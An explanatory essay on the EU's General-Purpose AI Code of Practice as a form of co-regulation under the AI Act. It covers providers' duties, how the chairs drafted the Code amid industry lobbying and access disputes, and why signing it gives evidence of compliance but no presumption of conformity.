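# The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Co-Regulation

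## The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and the idea of co-regulation

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document on how companies that develop large, adaptable artificial intelligence models can meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the text on 10 July 2025. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its articles on these models are short and general, and the Code supplies the detail. A company that signs the Code can cite it when the regulator asks how the company complies with the Act.

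European lawyers call this kind of arrangement co-regulation. The law sets the objectives, private parties help work out the details, and public authority backs the result. The Code fits this description in most respects, but the few in which it doesn't affect how much one can expect of it.

### Two tiers of duties

A general-purpose AI model is a component from which other companies build products. The legal definition, which appears in Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, requires the model to display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be open to integration into many downstream systems. The most familiar examples are the language models behind chatbots. One such model may be used in a customer-service tool, a coding assistant and a search engine, each from a different firm. The provider is the company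 or body that develops the model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places such a model on the Union market, so a Californian or Chinese developer has the same duties there as a French one.

Article 53 applies to every provider of general-purpose models. INNOQ's *Article 53*, a plain-language guide, summarizes it as four duties: keep technical documentation of the model, give information to companies that build on it, comply with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model carries systemic risk.

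Article 55 adds a second tier of duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft and tampering.

The Act separates the tiers by capability, which is hard to measure, so the legislature added a numerical threshold. According to a question-and-answer page of the European Commission, systemic risk attaches to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Compute is a proxy for capability that a provider can estimate from the hardware and running time before training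 ends, when nobody yet knows what the finished model can do. Because the threshold only creates a presumption, the Commission can also designate a model below it whose capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. Legally, it is a function of the Commission, not a separate agency. The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states and advises on how to apply the Act. National authorities enforce many other parts of the Act, but only the Commission supervises and enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

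The duties arrived in stages:

| Date | What began |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act entered into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55 began to bind providers placing new models on the market |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission could enforce the duties with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

For a year, nobody could fine providers for breaching their duties. The fines can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis from early 2025. The Digital Omnibus, the amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category covering uses such as recruitment. The duties on models remained in force. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

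### Why the legislature left the detail to a code

Articles 53 and 55 set out what a provider must achieve but give little detail on how. Article 55 requires companies to "mitigate" systemic risk, for example, without specifying which risks count, which tests suffice or how much remaining risk is tolerable. The legislature left these gaps deliberately. Article 56, whose amended text is in *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, lists issues that a code should settle instead, including how detailed the training-data summary must be, what types of systemic risk exist and where they come from, and how providers should assess and manage them.

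Speed was another reason. Parliament and Council need many months to amend even a few articles of a regulation. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in 2025, for example, and it took effect in July 2026. The AI Office can update a code without that procedure, and it plans to review this one at least every two years. That is still slow compared with the pace of the technology, but much faster than legislation.

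The EU usually supplements a general duty with a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Anyone who follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat the duty as met unless someone shows otherwise. No such standard for general-purpose models existed when the duties began, and the field was not an obvious candidate for one. The European Commission's *Better Regulation Toolbox* (2023), its handbook for officials who design legislation, advises them to ask whether a domain is "mature enough" for standards and whether the standards bodies can finish before the law applies. Methods for evaluating frontier models were new in 2024, and providers had twelve months before the duties began. Standards for high-risk AI systems, where the Act does rely on them, were late, and the European Parliament and Council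 conceded in the recitals of their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the delay had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance only until a harmonised standard appears. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* therefore compares the possibility of standards to a sword of Damocles over the whole effort. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance (Article 55, closing part, in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*).

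### Self-regulation, co-regulation and direct regulation

In direct regulation, the simplest of the three, the legislature writes binding rules, usually in a regulation or a directive, and public authorities enforce them. If Parliament and the Council had specified in Article 55 which evaluations a provider must run and what results would bar a release, they would have regulated directly.

In December 2003, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission signed an agreement that gave them their first common definitions of the alternatives. *European parliament council commission interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (Voermans, 2003) reproduces the official text.

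That agreement defines self-regulation as the possibility for companies, social partners, non-governmental organisations or associations to adopt common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves". They need no legislative mandate, and the EU institutions generally take no position on the content. The Commission checks that the practice complies with the Treaty and may propose legislation if the participants do not follow it.

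Co-regulation begins with a legislative act. That act entrusts the attainment of its objectives to "parties which are recognised in the field", again companies, social partners, non-governmental organisations or associations. The agreement attached a procedure:

1. The legislative act states how far co-regulation may extend in the area, and what will follow if a party does not comply or the arrangement fails.
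2. The parties affected may conclude voluntary agreements on practical arrangements.
3. The Commission verifies that a draft agreement complies with EU law, and forwards it to Parliament and Council.
4. Where the act so provides, Parliament and Council have two months in which to suggest amendments or object, and they may ask the Commission for legislation instead.

The European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* records that a committee recommended approving the agreement and wanted Parliament to refuse any co-regulation whose founding legislation lacked provisions for verification and for calling the matter back. The three institutions also ruled out both co-regulation and self-regulation where fundamental rights or important political options were at stake, or where rules had to apply uniformly in all member states.

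Verbruggen (2017), in *Private Regulation in EU Better Regulation*, calls these definitions a conceptual straitjacket. In his reading, the 2003 text treats co-regulation as a way to implement legislation, apparently modelled on technical standards for products, and this approach had little success elsewhere. None of the environmental agreements that the Commission planned on the same pattern in 2002 existed by 2008. He also objects that the text presents private rules as a substitute for legislation, when in practice the two tend to operate together. The institutions replaced the agreement in 2016 and left the definitions out, so no official ones remain. The Commission's toolbox still gives working definitions of self-regulation and co-regulation, which guide its officials without binding them. It defines self-regulation as codes that an industry writes on its own initiative and enforces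 itself, though the Commission adds that this pure form is uncommon and that it is usually involved in some way. The definition of co-regulation stays close to that of 2003 but adds standardisation bodies to the recognised parties.

The other text of importance is the European Commission's *Principles for Better Self- and Co-Regulation* (2013), which grew out of its strategy on corporate social responsibility. A group of experts wrote a first version, and the Commission revised it after a public consultation in 2012. The Principles define neither term. They describe how a good scheme of either type works, and the Commission offers them as a benchmark, so they are more useful for judging a scheme than for classifying it. At the design stage they call for:

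- participants who represent as many as possible of the useful actors in the field;
- open preparation that involves public authorities, companies and civil society;
- clear objectives that start from well-defined baselines, with targets and indicators by which to evaluate the effect.

Once a scheme is running, participants should monitor themselves against the agreed indicators, publish the results, and evaluate impact as well as output. Complaints from outsiders should go to a panel of independent assessors, most of them non-participants. Breaches should lead to graduated sanctions, including exclusion.

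### Article 56 as a commission to draft

Article 56 requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" the drawing up of codes of practice, taking international approaches into account. The Office may invite all providers of general-purpose AI models, and the relevant national authorities, to participate. Civil society organisations, industry, academia, downstream providers and independent experts "may support the process". The article does not specify who writes the text.

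The AI Office and the AI Board must aim to ensure that a code covers at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, including the open issues already mentioned. They must also aim to ensure that it states its objectives clearly, contains commitments or measures to achieve them, with performance indicators only "as appropriate", and takes due account of the interests of everyone concerned, "including affected persons". Participants should report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done and the outcomes, measured against those indicators as appropriate, with allowance for each participant's size and capacity.

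The phrase "aim to ensure" creates only a duty of effort, so an AI Office that tried in good faith to obtain indicators and failed would have met its legal obligation. "As appropriate" weakens the duty further, because someone must decide when an indicator is appropriate and the article gives no test. Later provisions in the article are stronger. The Commission must assess whether the code covers the duties and publish its finding, and it may impose common rules of its own if no adequate code emerges. The code was due on 2 May 2025. The drafters finished it about ten weeks late, some three weeks before the duties began.

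The Code has three chapters, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page links to Articles 53 and 55. The Transparency chapter contains a standard form on which a provider documents its model. The Copyright chapter covers the policy a provider must have for complying with EU copyright law. Both chapters serve Article 53 and concern all providers. The Safety and Security chapter sets out practices for managing systemic risk. It serves Article 55 and concerns only the few providers whose models carry that risk. The Commission issued a separate template for the summary of training content.

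### Where the Code fits the definitions and where it strains them

Sorted by who does what, the arrangement is more public than the word "voluntary" suggests.

| Step | Who takes it | Public or private |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the duties | Parliament and Council | Public |
| Commissioning and convening | AI Office | Public |
| Writing the text | Thirteen independent experts | Private individuals, appointed by the AI Office |
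| Commenting on drafts | Providers, civil society, academia, rightsholders, member states | Mixed |
| Assessing adequacy | Commission, taking account of the AI Board's opinion | Public |
| Signing and carrying out | Providers | Private |
| Enforcing the AI Act | Commission | Public |

The Code has all the main elements of co-regulation: a legislative act with objectives, a stated scope for the code, verification by the Commission, and a legislative backstop in case the code fails. Although the 2003 agreement gave "codes of practice" as a typical example of self-regulation, this Code is not self-regulation, because providers did not adopt it amongst themselves and are bound by Articles 53 and 55 whether they sign or not.

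On a strict reading, the exclusions in the 2003 agreement would have ruled out co-regulation in this field, because the AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights and its rules on models apply uniformly across the Union. Those exclusions lapsed with the agreement in 2016, and under the toolbox, officials now cannot rule out such schemes in any policy area in advance. One could also argue that the Act itself provides the protection and the Code only offers one way of showing compliance. That argument is convincing for a documentation form but less so for the Safety and Security chapter, because deciding how much systemic risk the public should bear looks very much like an "important political option", which the 2003 agreement also excluded. Parliament, which in 2003 had wanted the power to call such texts back, has no formal say over the Code under Article 56, while member states have one through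 the AI Board.

The mandate falls short of the 2013 Principles on accountability to outsiders. The Principles call for targets and indicators without qualification, and for public monitoring results. Under Article 56, indicators are optional in practice, and participants report to the AI Office, but the reports need not be public. There is also no independent panel for complaints. The Commission's power to fine may make up for some of this, since the Principles were written for schemes that often lacked any such power. But fines punish breaches of the Act, and without indicators it is difficult to tell whether the Code is achieving its objectives.

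The Code fits the 2003 definition of co-regulation least well in who drafted it. Under that definition, the parties affected by the law reach an agreement among themselves, which is meant to draw on their experience. Here, the affected companies commented on drafts and then decided whether to sign the finished text. Independent experts led the drafting, although Article 56 mentions them only among those who may "support" the process. The phrase "parties which are recognised in the field" could be stretched to cover these thirteen experts, and Verbruggen's advice to use the definitions functionally would favour doing so. Still, a text by experts whom the regulator selected differs from an agreement among industry. How far the companies shaped it anyway depends on what happened during the drafting.

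## How the Code was drafted

The European AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force. Under its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), independent experts would write the text within nine months, anyone with a demonstrable stake could comment, and model providers would get extra meetings with the writers. Article 56 of the Act required the Office only to encourage and facilitate a code, so the Office chose most of this design itself.

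### The thirteen chairs

The Office invited academics and other independent experts to apply as chairs or vice-chairs of four working groups. It looked for expertise, the ability to run a consultation of this size, and independence, meaning no financial or other interest that could affect impartiality. Applicants had to declare any direct or indirect interests connected with the Code. The posts were unpaid but required weekly work and some intensive periods until April 2025. The Office said only that it "might" release appointees' declarations and CVs.

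It announced thirteen names on 30 September 2024. IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduces the list with short biographies.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (ELLIS Alicante Foundation); Alexander Peukert (Goethe University Frankfurt) | Rishi Bommasani (Stanford); Céline Castets-Renard (University of Ottawa) |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald (Medical University of Vienna) | Marta Ziosi (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative); Alexander Zacherl (independent systems designer) |
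| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal and Mila) | Daniel Privitera (KIRA Center, Berlin); Nitarshan Rajkumar (University of Cambridge) |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake (Stanford) | Markus Anderljung (Center for a New American Security); Anka Reuel (Stanford) |

Nine of the thirteen group leaders worked on systemic risk and four on transparency and copyright. Ten had an EU nationality. Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Schaake had sat in the European Parliament for ten years. None of the biographies mentions a current job at a model provider, but the independence test did not exclude people who had worked in the industry. Zacherl had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, before helping to build the UK's AI Safety Institute. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*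 (2024) reports that three Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had questioned the timing of the appointments and the leaders' international expertise.

Formally, the chairs were more like editors than authors. Their main task was to synthesise participants' submissions, and participants were supposed to look for common ground. But some of the demands were incompatible, so in practice the chairs chose between them. If publishers want developers to check the legal status of every dataset they buy, and developers refuse, no synthesis can satisfy both.

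### The plenary and the provider workshops

Everyone else took part through an online plenary. Organisations had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, its public list of lobbyists. Providers, industry associations and downstream companies, which build products on another firm's model, had to show existing or planned operations in the EU. Civil society and rightsholder organisations needed a presence in the EU and had to represent a wider group, so the Office advised individual rightsholders to go through an association. Academics participated as individuals and could live anywhere. Participants could join as many working groups as they liked and comment on each draft, during meetings or afterwards in writing.

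The Office regarded providers as the Code's main addressees and gave them a second channel by inviting them to workshops with the chairs in every drafting round. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), it ran under Chatham House rules, which let people use what they hear without saying who said it. The Office promised to send high-level minutes to all plenary participants. The chairs also met representatives of the member states and of the European Parliament.

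### Nearly 1,000 participants or over 1,400

The Commission has published two quite different figures for participation. The lower one comes from the kick-off plenary on 30 September 2024, which nearly 1,000 people attended, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes them as the eligible respondents to the call. Officials and participants were still using this figure in 2025.

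When the Code came out on 10 July 2025, the Commission's press release mentioned "over 1,000 stakeholders", while the AI Office thanked more than 1,400 in a closing message to participants, reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission now uses the larger number for the whole process since July 2024, and includes in it the member states represented in the AI Board. The first figure probably counts the people admitted at the beginning, and the second everyone who took part at some point. Neither counts organisations, of which there were nearly four hundred according to *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl.

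The Commission also reports over 1,600 written submissions but does not break down the total. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 427 responses to the opening consultation, 354 to the first draft and 336 to the second, which add up to 1,117. If the Commission's total includes the consultation, the third draft drew about 480 responses or more. If it covers only comments on drafts, as the AI Office's closing message suggests, the third draft drew over 900. In both cases, the third draft received more responses than either earlier draft.

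The remaining figure is 40 workshops. The AI Office counted only 18 working-group meetings and plenaries open to all categories of participant, so more than half of the 40 presumably had a narrower audience, such as providers or member states.

### What changed between the drafts

| Text | Published | Structure | Time for written comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 22 Measures; Sub-Measures and performance indicators mostly to follow | 14 days |
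| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Commitments, Measures and sample indicators | 27 days, over Christmas |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 18 Commitments with Measures; no indicators | 19 days |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | 12 Commitments with Measures | None |

The third draft had one Commitment on documentation, one on copyright and sixteen on safety and security. The final Code still has one each on documentation and copyright, but only ten on safety and security. The number of Commitments is a poor guide to how demanding the text is, because the chairs merged some provisions and cut others. For example, independent external evaluation had its own Measure in the first draft but was moved to an appendix on model evaluation in the final Code.

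In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs planned to divide the text into Measures, Sub-Measures and key performance indicators. The indicators would have served as evidence that a provider had carried out a Sub-Measure. For severe risks, the chairs considered attaching many indicators to each Sub-Measure, or linking them in "if-then" form, so that a model found to have a given capability would need given safeguards, with indicators to guide them. In the second draft, which the European Commission (2024) published that December, the chairs included sample indicators, some quantitative and some qualitative, and asked for comments. By March they had removed the indicators. They announced that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead and that readers should not expect indicators in the final version.

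The third draft's introduction contains no fuller explanation. One possible reason is that the science of measuring these risks was young, and the chairs had warned from the start against unnecessary proxy metrics, which a company can satisfy without reducing the risk. The words "as appropriate" in Article 56 left room for the decision. The drawback is that a regulator relying on reports alone can learn what a provider did but has no agreed standard for judging whether it was enough.

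The first draft's risk taxonomy included cyber offence, biological risks, loss of control over autonomous models and large-scale disinformation, according to AI News' *EU introduces draft regulatory guidance for AI models*. In the second draft, the chairs divided the list into systemic risks, which providers always had to assess, and "additional risks for consideration". Large-scale illegal discrimination was in the mandatory group. Google and Microsoft asked for its removal, using identical wording in lobby papers obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory. In the third draft, it moved to the optional group, and providers had to examine it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

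The sequence suggests influence but does not prove it. The change also had a legal rationale, because much weaker models can discriminate too, so the risk is arguably not specific to the most capable ones. MEPs who had negotiated the Act were not persuaded. In March 2025 a group including Brando Benifei, Parliament's rapporteur (lead negotiator) on the Act, wrote to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen of their "grave concern" that the drafts were watering down the Act, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

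The final Code keeps a short mandatory list of systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Discrimination did not return to the list, but providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. That was enough for Benifei to welcome the Code in July with his co-chair Michael McNamara, as CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025) reports.

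An unnamed non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies also resisted the requirement for external evaluation. The final text still requires independent outside evaluators to test a model, unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed or the provider has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable in a field with few evaluators, but it makes the requirement depend on whether qualified evaluators are available.

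### Who had access to the chairs

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation based on insider interviews and confidential lobby papers. They found that the reported invitation list for the provider workshops included fifteen US companies, nearly half the total. The other 350 or so organisations could attend only the plenaries and working-group meetings, where they couldn't unmute themselves or write comments. They submitted questions in advance through an online polling tool and voted on one another's questions, and the AI Office would normally consider the ten most popular.

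Some of the grievances were mundane. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen to look for allies. Sources said that the promised minutes of the provider workshops never reached the other participants. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19, the organisers told them that only minor changes were possible by then. Reporters Without Borders left the process.

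*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the Commission denied that technology companies had more access. That denial is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's own call, which gave providers workshops that the others could not attend. A better defence is that providers bear the duties and know what is technically feasible, and that the Act did not oblige the Office to admit civil society. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise for roughly these reasons. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. It was right about the number of participants, but the campaign groups have the stronger case that providers had more time with the chairs.

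Comments from outside the workshops had some effect. Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, writes in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) that it contributed to all four working groups and found most of its recommendations in the final Code. It also praises the efforts to respond to feedback at each stage.

The process was least open at the end. Written comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, and the chairs finished the text over the next hundred days without publishing another draft. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) alleges that during this period the Commission gave a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. The allegation is worth taking seriously because Nemitz was a senior Commission official until that year, but the article is an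 opinion piece that argues for a stricter Code.

### Rightsholders and copyright

Copyright caused more conflict than any safety provision, according to the same non-profit representative. The early drafts asked providers to carry out due diligence on datasets obtained from third parties. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* explains that the drafts also asked for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to avoid piracy sites and obey robots.txt, a file that sets out what crawlers may take from a website. Google and Microsoft objected that some of the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof.

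The third draft replaced due diligence with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and a ban on infringing uses of the model with reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) says the copyright section kept the core measures in a simpler and clearer form. This understates the change, because a duty to make reasonable efforts is weaker than a duty to check. The final Copyright chapter has no measure on third-party datasets.

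Writers' organisations also wanted a title-by-title list of the works used in training. They say that without one, authors cannot complain or check whether a provider respected their refusal. The chairs could not have settled this alone, because the AI Office was separately preparing the template for the training-data summary.

### Companies and the US government

The companies complained mainly that the Code went beyond the Act. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft raised similar objections with member states. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025), a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" from working groups "led by members of civil society". The last point is misleading, because most of the working group chairs were academics and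 only a few worked for non-profits.

The European Commission replied that the Code imposes no obligations and only helps providers meet the ones they already have. This is formally correct, since nobody has to sign, but it doesn't quite answer the objection. Where the Act uses the word "mitigate" and the Code describes particular steps, a company may reasonably think it could have satisfied the law with fewer. The companies' case was strongest where a draft required something with no clear basis in Articles 53 or 55. Their objection to detail as such was weakest, because Article 56 calls for a code to provide it.

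The US government sided with the companies. Euronews (2025) reported in April that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission objecting to the Code. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, the mission called the Code excessively burdensome and urged a pause in implementing the AI Act. European executives, including the heads of Airbus and BNP Paribas, also asked for a pause (Verdict, 2025). The Commission did not grant one for the duties the Code covers. It is difficult to establish from outside whether the pressure softened the final text, because the chairs were working without a public draft during those months.

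### The missed deadline

The third draft was about a month late because the chairs wanted it to reflect the feedback and be legally robust, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*. When the deadline of 2 May 2025 passed without a final text, the Commission said one would appear before August.

The Act attaches no consequence to missing the May date, and the Commission's power to impose common rules depended on the 2 August deadline. But the delay left providers 23 days to prepare instead of three months. Participants had the opposite complaint, and the European Writers' Council protested to Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure" with short deadlines and documents that arrived without notice. Both complaints were fair, since the Act allowed nine months and the Office spent the first two on applications and appointments.

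### What appointed experts solve and leave open

Outside experts wrote the Code. This removes the most familiar defect of industry codes, which is that firms decide how strict their own rules should be. The chairs had no product to protect, so they could keep a provision that providers resisted, as they did with external evaluation.

Companies also had influence because they could refuse to sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the providers' signatures, and that the drafters therefore had to give providers enough to get them to sign. In February 2025, five months before the final text, Meta announced that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission strengthened the threat of refusal by treating signatures as the measure of success. They point out that the Act binds non-signatories anyway and that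 the Commission could give the Code general validity without the companies' agreement.

Each signature mattered more because so few companies were involved. The chairs wrote the third draft assuming that only a small number of providers would have models with systemic risk, and the AI Office's information seemed to confirm this. In their closing statement, they estimated that they had written for about 5 to 15 providers. Drafters writing for such a small group can assume specialist staff and large budgets, but the resulting rules would suit a market with fifty such developers less well. The chairs expected the Code to need regular updates in any case.

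The chairs' mandate is a weaker point of the process. They decided, among other things, to leave discrimination off the list of risks every provider must assess. This was a political judgment made by thirteen people appointed by the AI Office. The Office also oversaw the drafting, hired the contractor that supported it and then helped to assess whether the result was adequate. Parliament had no formal say, so the MEPs who had negotiated the Act could only try to influence the Code by writing to the Commission.

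The chairs faced strict conflict-of-interest rules, but the contractors' independence is more doubtful. The Office hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS, which according to insiders organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the chairs. Wavestone had a partnership with Microsoft to deploy its Copilot assistant in French companies. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services, and CEPS had Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon's cloud business and Apple among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may be problematic from a democratic point of view. Summarising hundreds of submissions gives contractors influence because few people can read them all. There is no public evidence, though, that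 the contractors slanted their summaries.

In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Kroet notes that in a 2020 case the Ombudsman warned against giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the relevant market. No decision on the 2025 complaint appears to be public.

The Ombudsman did take up another complaint, about the Code's content. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, objected that the Act requires providers to document their models' energy consumption, while the Code excuses them when data are missing (Bertuzzi, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, 2025). The inquiry opened on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*,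 2026). The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists it among the ongoing cases.

The Commission told Lagodinsky that it could only judge the Code adequate or inadequate as a whole and could not amend part of it. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* (2026) asks the Commission to justify that position. The working groups finished on the day the Code was published. If the Commission is right about its powers, a provision that conflicts with the Act can stay in place until the AI Office organises an update, and no one outside the Office can make it start one.

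## What signing the Code gives a provider in law

A provider that signs the Code can use it as evidence that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has promised signatories simpler supervision. But following the Code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity, which the Act attaches to harmonised standards. Suppose a provider leaves energy consumption out of a model's documentation because the data are missing, as the Code allows, and the Commission later concludes that the Act required a figure. The provider could cite the Code as evidence of compliance, but it could not rely on a presumption that it had complied.

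### The wording of Articles 53(4) and 55(2)

Article 53(4) deals with the duties of all providers of general-purpose AI models, and Article 55(2) repeats it almost word for word for models with systemic risk. In the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), each paragraph contains three rules:

1. Providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears.
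2. Compliance with a harmonised standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity", to the extent that the standard covers the duties.
3. Providers who neither adhere to an approved code nor comply with a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

The legislature dealt with codes and standards in consecutive sentences but mentioned the presumption of conformity only for standards. A few more words would have extended it to codes, so the omission looks deliberate. The European Commission (2025) drew the same contrast in its guidelines for providers, published eight days after the Code. DLA Piper's blog, Technology's Legal Edge, gave companies the same reading in *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

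The Digital Omnibus removed most of the remaining doubt. In a recital, the European Parliament and Council wrote that the codes "have limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". Recitals explain a law but are not binding, and this one came two years after the articles it interprets. However, the same institutions adopted both texts, and nothing in the binding articles contradicts the recital.

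### The best case for a presumption

Some accounts still describe the Code's effect as much like a presumption. A Wikipedia article on the Code, for example, says EU regulators "will assume" that providers who follow it meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

A respectable legal argument supports this view. A right to "rely on" a code must have some legal effect. The Act requires proof of alternative means of compliance only from providers who follow neither a code nor a standard, which implies that a provider who follows a code has already shown enough, at least provisionally. The Commission would also find it awkward to fine a company for doing exactly what a code required when the Commission itself had found that code adequate. A signatory facing such a fine would certainly invoke the EU law principle of legitimate expectations, under which people can hold an authority to precise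 assurances it has given them.

The argument was stronger before July 2026, when the Commission could still formally approve a code for the whole Union. It now supports the narrower conclusion that adherence is good evidence of compliance, which the Commission can weigh against other evidence and find insufficient. Under a presumption, the Commission would have to treat the duty as met until someone proved otherwise.

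The Code's own text is weaker evidence against the presumption than one might expect. According to its objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A rebuttable presumption isn't conclusive either, so the sentence is compatible with one. It only excludes the idea that adherence ends the inquiry, which hardly anyone had suggested. The wording of the two articles and the 2026 recital are much better grounds for denying the presumption.

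### How a presumption works for harmonised standards

A technical standard has no special legal effect until the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes how a standard is prepared for citation. The standards body labels each clause as normative (a requirement) or informative (background). An annex then links the requirements to specific provisions of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the links. A company can therefore see which clauses it must follow to get the presumption of conformity, and which duties that presumption covers.

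The duty stays in place, but once a company has shown that it met the relevant clauses, the burden of proof shifts to the authority, which must prove that the company breached the duty anyway.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), where two non-profit organisations sought free access to toy safety standards, the Court of Justice explained how to rebut the presumption. A challenger must show either that the product does not meet the standard or that the standard is deficient. The Court also confirmed that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and the organisations won access partly for that reason.

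The Court of Justice had already ruled in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards are part of EU law. An Irish builder had sued its supplier over crushed rock that damaged a building in Dublin. The Court held that it could interpret the harmonised standard for the rock, but that neither the standard nor the presumption attached to it bound the Irish judges when they decided whether the supplier had kept its contract. A presumption therefore protects a company against the authorities that enforce the legislation, but it may do little in a private lawsuit. The Code is likely to give signatories even less protection in such a case.

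In *James Elliott Construction*, the Court treated a standard as part of EU law partly because the Commission controlled how it was developed and partly because citing it in the Official Journal had legal effects. The AI Office had at least as much control over the Code, but the Code lacks those legal effects, so it is uncertain whether the Court would treat the Code as part of EU law too.

A member state or the European Parliament can also formally object to a standard. The Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's citation, which limits or removes the presumption of conformity for every company. Parliament has no comparable right to object to the Code.

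Following a standard is optional in principle, but companies have strong reasons to do it. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes standards as cheaper and safer for producers than working directly from the legal text, and concludes that they are less voluntary than the Commission argues. The Code has some of the same appeal even without the presumption of conformity, because a company that departs from it has to design and defend an alternative.

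In *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, expects a standard for general-purpose models in August 2027 or later. In January 2026, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* reported that even the overdue standards for high-risk systems had not yet been published, so no company could claim the presumption.

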